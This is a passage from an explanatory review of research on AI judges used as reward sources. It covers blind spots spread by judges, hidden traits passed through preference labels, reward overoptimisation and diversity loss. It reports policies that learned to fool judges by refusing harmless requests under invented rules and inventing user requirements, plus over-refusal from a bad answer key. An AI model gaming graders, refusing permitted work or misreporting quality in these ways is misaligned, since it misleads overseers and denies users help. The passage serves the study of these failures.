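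The vote works because the reward mostly teaches the model when to rely on its own answers, and how often those answers agree already provides much of that information. The vote also doesn't introduce an outside judge's doubts about a whole type of question. It fails when the model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, when between 20 and 25 of Qwen's samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, and the model trained this way scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but developers need some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

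Better-informed graders still helped a little. Models trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes, and models trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher. Neither grader led the models to refuse to name any capital of a former state that they had known, so using an AI judge does not always create this kind of blind spot.

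### What the experiment says about the source of feedback

Training with an answer key can also teach a model to refuse. The key for NQ-open lists only a few short versions of each answer, and it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate check counted as right. The keys for the other two question sets rejected 4–13% of such answers.

On NQ-open, the judge wrongly rejected answers to all kinds of questions, and as a result the models refused all kinds of questions too. Llama refused 70% of new questions and ended with a slightly lower reward than before training. In four of the six Qwen runs, the model answered "I don't know" to every question. These four models had also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked refusals, the models got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

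This supports the view that the pattern of errors matters more than whether a human or an AI made them. A group of human labellers who doubted unfamiliar answers might well produce the same blind spot. But Yue and Vance didn't train any models on human labels. People only checked a sample of the correctness labels, and they agreed with the AI-assisted check on 93% of the items they could settle.

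The experiment also made refusal unusually easy to learn, because a model could always answer "I don't know" and earn half a point. Both lost categories came from PopQA. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and blind spots spread more weakly in three smaller models. Yue and Vance used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and penalised drift from the starting model. Without that penalty, models changed many more of their answers to new questions, and Llama lost much of its accuracy in two runs with a lenient judge.

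No one has yet shown the same effect in open-ended writing. As a first step, Yue and Vance had two judges assess answers to 1,200 harmless requests. They expected the judges to reject answers to some categories of request far more often than others. The rejections were not concentrated in this way, so there was no blind spot to pass on to a model, and they did not train one. Their paper lists this among several predictions that failed.

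### Whether labels can pass on hidden traits

All the errors that spread in these experiments were tied to something visible in the question or answer. A judge might also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the text it is judging. Research on this possibility began with Cloud and colleagues' 2025 report of "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

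In that experiment, the teacher wrote the training data. A judge in AI feedback only compares or scores answers that the trained model has written, which leaves much less room for a hidden signal. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preference labels alone can carry such a signal. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy acted as the judge and calculated how much more probable each sequence became when the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The sequence with the largest increase was labeled the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest the rejected answer.

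Magistrali and colleagues trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They then asked both models 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. When the judge's animal was the lion, the model trained on the original labels gave "lion" a higher probability than the other model did on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, the latter about what chance would produce.

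This judge is unusual because the calculation isolates the effect of the animal prompt and discards the judge's other preferences. When Magistrali and colleagues had the same model simply choose between two sequences, the effect disappeared or reversed. The model trained on the original labels favoured the judge's animal more than its reversed-label counterpart on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Judges fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results.

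*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to ordinary reinforcement learning by using the judge's whole score as the reward. The trained models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the log probability it gave the list. For each run, Kim and Choi trained a matching model with a judge that preferred a different animal.

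They explain the effect of one training step with an approximation:

$$\Delta B \approx \eta\sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

Here $B$ measures the model's preference for one animal over the other, $\eta$ is the training step size, and $A(c_i)$ is the judge's score for answer $c_i$ relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. The term $k(c_i)$ is how much making that answer more likely also shifts the preference. A hidden trait can therefore spread if the judge happens to give higher scores to answers that push the model toward the trait, even though the answers never mention it. With invented words, for example, judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name.

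Kim and Choi found that the preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average. The animal that the model actually named shifted in only two settings, and chance could explain both shifts. When Kim and Choi removed the difference between the two judges' scores in two settings, the effect disappeared in both, which is good evidence that the scores caused it.

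They also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the models' descriptions of their own manner had shifted in six of twelve settings, four times towards the judge's preference and twice away from it. When the models had to choose between two descriptions, their choices shifted towards the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model. These judges' preferences did affect their scores, but the answers they favoured were different and didn't push the trained model in the same direction. The risk seems greatest when a model learns from a copy of itself, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where models judged their own answers. Human labellers don't share a model's weights, so this kind of transfer would occur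 only with AI feedback.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning from numbers depended on the size of the LoRA add-on, disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and usually weakened or vanished when the model's instructions changed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this fragility is partly due to the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every size of add-on. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. Training all the weights also transferred it, but only with far more data.

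Feng and colleagues also found that keeping a model close to its starting point can strengthen hidden transfer. In one experiment with preference pairs, transfer increased when they raised DPO's $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drift, from 0.04 to 0.16. There was almost no transfer at 0.02. Developers can't assume that this penalty will protect a model from a judge's hidden traits.

Those pairs came from a method that can affect unrelated models as well. Developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues in 2026, it selects examples from an existing preference dataset without changing their labels. Each pair gets the score

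$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $s$ an instruction that describes a trait. A high score means that the instruction makes the selecting model lean further towards the preferred answer.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a small model to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in this way, once for sycophancy and once for a desire to harm people. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait in the small model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on random pairs. A biased AI filter could therefore change a model's character even if every label it kept were reasonable. But unlike the number sequences, these pairs contained ordinary conversation, so they may have carried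 faint traces of the trait that any model could learn.

Hu and colleagues could often detect the trait before training. They searched for the instruction that best explained the preferences in the data, then had another model read it and predict how training would change behaviour. One instruction recovered from the sycophancy data included the words "I will only compliment you". For almost every model, at least one of three searches revealed the trait, while searches on random pairs almost always produced generic instructions. Every dataset with a trait had been built to carry it, so it is unclear how well the method would find a trait that a judge introduced by accident.

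## Whether stronger judges prevent the loss

Many of the mistakes described so far came from weak judges, such as GPT-3.5 in the Tencent experiment and open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters in Yue and Vance's. It is reasonable to expect such mistakes to become rarer as judges improve. But reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, so even a judge that is right about nearly all ordinary answers can be a poor source of reward if the policy finds the answers the judge gets wrong.

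### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a policy gains from a flawed reward before it starts to get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's labels. They then optimised answers against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

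The simplest method they used was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This involves no training, but the selected answers still differ from the policy's usual ones, by a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

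where $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Take invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. Choosing from about 147 answers gives a $d$ of 2, where the gain peaks at 1. Choosing from 60,000 gives a $d$ of about 3.2 and a gain of only 0.66. At a $d$ of 4 the gain is back to zero, so the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random. That would take about 24 million answers, far more than Gao and colleagues tried. They had settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

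For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d(a-b\log d)$, and the policy moved much further from its starting point before quality peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4-judged win rates instead of the gold score.

Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that using a larger policy didn't make the gold score start falling much sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

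Random errors alone would not produce this decline. If true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of measured reward brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every point is real, so quality would rise more slowly than the reward but never fall. Because quality did fall, the errors must have been of some other kind, such as ones that grow as the answers become more unusual.

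These results suggest that a stronger judge delays the loss but may not prevent it. But the gold model was also a proxy. The experiment measured how well small models copied a large one, and any fault they shared with it would have counted as quality.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Current judges can reason at length before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether this reasoning prevents over-optimisation. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first. These were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then rewarded for accurate scores.

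The trained judges supplied the reward for training policies based on three small models, for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judges nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the fall.

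With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. It refused harmless requests by citing an invented rule, then added text that presented the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this, but it still gave the answers high scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would have wrongly concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

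The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the judge preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The policy, which has 8 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to add requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

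The two policies based on Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so training against a reasoning judge does not always produce a deception that works this widely. It is also hard to tell in advance which judges will resist deception, and their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor guide.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
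| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from reward alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Policies earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b only when they were trained with judges that had copied its reasoning, and those judges needed to reason at length. When the copied reasoning averaged 43 tokens instead of 982, the policy's scores fell here too. These judges may have copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit one judge could also exploit the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their gold judge was an AI, and no human raters scored the answers, so high gold scores are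 not evidence that the answers were good.

### Convincing answers to maths problems

Researchers can check a judge's approval against the truth on problems with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B answer questions from GSM8K, the school maths test, and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers to new questions, up from 72% at the start, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's approval was not inflated.

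Accuracy was so low because Zhou had turned off the model's step-by-step thinking and required a short, fixed format. This gave the judge's errors more room to grow. If a model is right with probability $c$, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of right ones, then

$$\text{approval}-\text{accuracy}=(1-c)f-cm$$

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be at most 80 points when accuracy is 20% and at most 10 points when accuracy is 90%. When Zhou let the models reason, their accuracy started at 76–88% and the gaps ended at 9–13 points. The headline result therefore applies mainly to tasks that a model often gets wrong.

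Larger judges also accepted more wrong answers after training. Qwen3 14B accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, even though its verdicts had not been used as the reward. Zhou also combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. Acceptance of wrong answers still rose, from 44% to 65%. Using the panel's verdict as the reward when training a policy made this worse, as Yue and Vance had also found. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

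Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges of different sizes more systematically. Wang trained two small Qwen 2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K questions using GRPO, with a judge's estimate of correctness as the reward. Before training, the smaller policy answered 33% of new questions correctly.

| Judge | Answers approved at the start | Answers approved after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
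|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge did less damage, but even the best judge only avoided harm. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. With an answer key, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more than it did from the judges. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with the answer key, so the judges don't explain its lack of improvement.

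Across model families, a judge's size did not reliably predict how many wrong answers it would accept. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 76%, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 89%. The errors that judges accepted could be very simple. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen judge accepted the answer.

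In Haosen Wang's study, a judge's own accuracy seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. The smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge was further behind its judge than the larger policy was behind a 7-billion-parameter one, yet it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. This is some evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that a judge will fail when it loses its lead, however good it is. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effects of accuracy and lead statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the study can't show what happens when a policy clearly overtakes its judge.

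Wang and colleagues' policy learned to exploit most of the biases they added to a judge's scores, even though the judge was far larger than the policy (27 billion parameters against 4 billion). How soon the policy exploited a bias depended on how common the rewarded feature was in successful answers, relative to unsuccessful ones, during the first 60 steps of training. In the three runs where the odds of finding the feature were nearly equal in both groups, exploitation began after 68 to 116 steps. In the two runs where the odds were only a little over half as high in successful answers, it began after 460 to 478 steps.

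This may be because training on real quality makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. If the pattern holds for natural biases, it weakens the case that stronger judges will prevent the loss. A better judge will probably lose its crude biases first. A bias toward detail or careful structure is harder to remove because those features often accompany good answers, and a policy would discover it quickly.

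### Whether capability brings better judgement

A more capable judge can solve more maths problems but may not be better at judging work with no correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 proposal pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

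Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The rest scored close to the 50% expected by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the models' ranking is unreliable.

Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 60% at its highest. Of the five models tested at different effort settings, it was the only one that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them separately.

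Some of the models' errors came from biases that developers might be able to correct. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

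The human standard is also uncertain. Researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and their initial preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. A commenter on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score therefore shows that a model can't predict what these researchers preferred, but the model may still be able to recognise good research.

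Judgement may be easier to learn when later events show who was right. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two directions partway through a long task, and uses the recorded outcome to determine which was better. It reports that one model can learn this skill from another, and that better judgement makes agents more successful. Many of the answers people want from a chatbot can't be checked against an outcome in this way.

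In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who didn't know the source rated proposals written by AI models below that year's human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. This finding is about writing proposals rather than judging them, but a judge with similar strengths would reward good presentation more reliably than a good chance of success.

A more capable policy is also better at finding what a judge rewards. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his impression as a user, not a measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

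### Remedies besides a stronger judge

Optimists can reply that developers could change how a judge reaches a verdict, give it more information or limit how hard they train against it, instead of relying on its general ability.

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one. Qwen3 4B accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject the given one if uncertain. Making it commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2%. The judge could already solve 93% of the problems, so it had failed to use what it knew. Krumdick and colleagues found a different failure in GPT-4o, which mostly struggled to judge questions it couldn't answer.

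In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When its verdicts served as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy barely changed, so the method prevented deception but taught the policy little or no extra maths.

If the judge works out its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. That limit gives little protection when the judge is weak. In Zhou's programming test, a judge picked the best of 16 programs for each problem. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between approval and accuracy fell from 38 to 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap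 grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't have. Shi and colleagues showed that reference answers help with open-ended work, but someone has to supply good ones.

Stopping training early takes less compute. Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift from the starting model had much the same effect as ending training sooner, and didn't improve quality at any given distance from that model. To stop at the peak, though, developers need a measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. In the experiment at Meta and Yale, developers relying on the gold judge's scores would have kept training. In many of Haosen Wang's runs, accuracy never rose noticeably, so stopping early would have preserved little gain.

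Developers can also train the reward model on more preference labels, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model of training that the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ the divergence allowed from the starting model, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If $p$ is 0.1 and $K$ is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 27%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

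The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before they know anything about the answers' quality. They could instead update the reward model during training by collecting labels on the policy's latest answers. This should correct mistakes the reward model makes because those answers are unlike any it has seen.

However, refreshing the reward model helps only if the new labels come from someone or something that can recognise the fault in the answers. Zhou's model judged its own latest answers in every round, and after five rounds its approval rate was still about 90%, with no clear rise in accuracy. At Meta and Yale, the researchers recognised the fault by reading the answers themselves.

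## Effects on variety, tone and style

A judge that reads one answer, or compares two, can't tell whether the model has given much the same answer to everyone else who asked. Each answer may score well even as the model uses fewer ideas, repeats the same phrases and writes everything in one tone. Critics of AI feedback think this is likely when a single judge, with one set of preferences, labels all the training data. Human preferences can also narrow a model's writing, so the question is whether an AI judge's preferences narrow it more.

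### Measuring variety

The most direct measure sorts a model's answers to one prompt by their main idea. If $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$, the effective number of ideas is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Four compare it to a river, and two each to a thief, a weaver and a sculptor. The effective number of ideas is 3.8, slightly below four because the river is more common than the others. After training, the model writes eight river metaphors, one about a thief and one about a weaver. It has dropped only one idea, but the effective number has halved to 1.9.

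Variety across models needs its own measure, because asking several models for ideas is of little use if they all give the same ones. One option is to pool the models' answers and divide the effective number of ideas in the pool by the average for a single model. If one model always writes about rivers and another always writes about thieves, each has one idea and the pool has two, so the ratio is 2. If both split their answers evenly between rivers and thieves, each model and the pool have two ideas, so the ratio is 1 and asking the second model adds no new ideas.

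Sorting answers by idea is slow, so many researchers compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

### Variety after human feedback

Some of the earliest careful evidence of narrowing concerns human feedback. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared an SFT version with one that had also received human feedback, and had each write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $D$ scores the variety in a set of texts, for example as 1 minus their average similarity, then variety within a prompt and across prompts are

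$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(O_i),\qquad V_{\text{across}}=D\big(\{o_1,\dots,o_N\}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $O_i$ the set of answers to prompt $i$ and $o_i$ a single answer from that set.

Human feedback greatly reduced variety among summaries of the same post, both in wording and in meaning. It made no meaningful difference to how often those summaries contradicted one another, though good summaries of one post shouldn't do so anyway. Variety across posts fell less, but the fall suggests the model had drifted towards one style whatever the post was about. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, variety across posts did not fall on the measures of wording and meaning, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to the effect. A stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model further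 reduced variety among summaries of the same post instead of restoring it.

For summaries, the gain in quality may be worth the loss of variety. GPT-4, standing in for human raters, scored the human-feedback model above the SFT model, and a reader usually wants only one summary of a post. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow instructions, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts.

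Supervised fine-tuning also affects variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model's output less varied or more varied than the data it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How alike current models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

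Some of this similarity is to be expected, because answers to the same request share a topic, a format and often a length, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 models in the original study by Jiang and colleagues. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of those pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

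Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the 43 models' metaphors about time mentioned a river. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 other models, 81% did. When the 617 new answers that settled on a single metaphor were sorted by idea, the effective number of ideas was only 1.9. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. These results can't show whether the models are narrower than human writers without data on how often people would choose a river today. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

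Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish the cause. The models may have learned from similar text, been trained on one another's output or received similar feedback.

### A taste for familiar text

Preference training would narrow a model's answers if judges liked familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters do. They measured familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to a text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to call the more probable answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being preferred was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

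They model the reward as the answer's true quality $r_{\text{true}}$ plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log of its starting probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. Among equally good answers, training raises each starting probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results. Suppose that a model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With a power of 2, the most common joke rises to 66%, and with a power of 4 to 87%. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 2.3 and then to 1.6, although nobody thinks the favourite joke is better.

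The data support the direction of this effect better than its size. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates can't be used in it directly.

AI judges appear to have a similar preference. An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports how often five pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, where 50% would be chance.

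| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | People | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer-v2 | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 59–62% |

GPT-4's choices favoured familiar text about as often as the human ratings in HelpSteer-v2 did, and more often than the human choices between summaries did. But the datasets contain different prompts and answers, and the test did not separate familiarity from correctness. The two human datasets also differ from each other as much as the summary choices differ from GPT-4's, so these figures can't establish whether GPT-4 or human judges prefer familiar text more strongly.

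An AI judge may also prefer its own writing. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of judges, one small model ranked itself joint first, though a single case doesn't establish a general rule. If the bias is common, it matters most when a model learns from a copy of itself. The judge would then favor text that the model already tends to write, and rewarding that text would make the model repeat itself more.

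Models can often still give varied answers when prompted differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. The average variety score across models rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged quality, scored both only about one point lower out of 100. Stories also became more varied, but lost almost three points in quality. As with the refusals in Yue and Vance's experiment, the loss of variety seems to affect what a model does by default more than what it can do.

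Rewording a request helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that an AI labeller could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to 34–35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but chance could explain that increase.

### Room for minority tastes

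Even with accurate labels, training can nearly eliminate a style that a minority of readers prefer. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer stories with a plain ending and 40% prefer an ornate one, and that a model writes each kind half the time. A reward model fitted to these readers' choices scores plain endings about 0.4 points higher. With a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 1, training raises the share of plain endings to 60%, which matches the readers' preferences. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it raises the share to 98%, so the readers who prefer ornate endings almost never get one.

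A consistent AI judge could make this worse. If it chose the plain ending 90% of the time, the lead would be 2.2 points, and even a $\beta$ of 1 would produce plain endings 90% of the time. Low noise is usually an advantage of AI labels, but here they omit useful information about how much readers disagree. Developers could restore some of it by softening the labels. Bai and colleagues did something similar, for a different reason, when they kept their judge's probabilities between 40% and 60%.

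Jiang and colleagues collected unusually detailed evidence on such disagreements. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 compared each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and AI judges followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when answers were of similar quality. Part of this drop is inevitable, because nearly equal ratings leave little for a judge to predict. More worryingly, reward models gave different scores to answers that people liked equally. Training on those scores pushes a model towards one answer even though people do not prefer it.

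### The goblin metaphors

A reward can also give a model a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

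The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced much of the increase to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

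During reinforcement learning, a separate reward had encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that this reward tended to score the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Each mention was harmless, even charming, so a judge that saw one answer at a time had little basis for marking it down, and the policy could get the higher score repeatedly.

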